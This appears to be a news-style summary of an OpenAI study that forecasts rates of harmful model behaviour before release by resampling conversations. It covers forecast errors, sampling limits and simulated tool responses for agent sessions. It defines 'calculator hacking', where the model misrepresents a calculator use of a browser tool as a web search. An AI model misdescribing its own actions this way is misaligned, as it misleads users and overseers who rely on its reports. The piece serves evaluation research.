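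The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the real rates. The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses. In "calculator hacking", the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Actual rate | Error factor |
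|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. Resampling did better in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

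To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. Because the same model was responding to the same kind of conversation, the rates should have differed from those on ChatGPT only by sampling error, but most of the largest errors remained. They suspect that their sampling software differed from the software that serves users. Without this mismatch, the largest error factor would have been about 2.5.

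Rare failures remain out of reach. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Researchers outside OpenAI can apply the method to public conversations, though less accurately. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, the average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

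Agents are harder to resample because their next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed, and an untested model could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then used a GPT-5.4-based checker to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. The checker mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.
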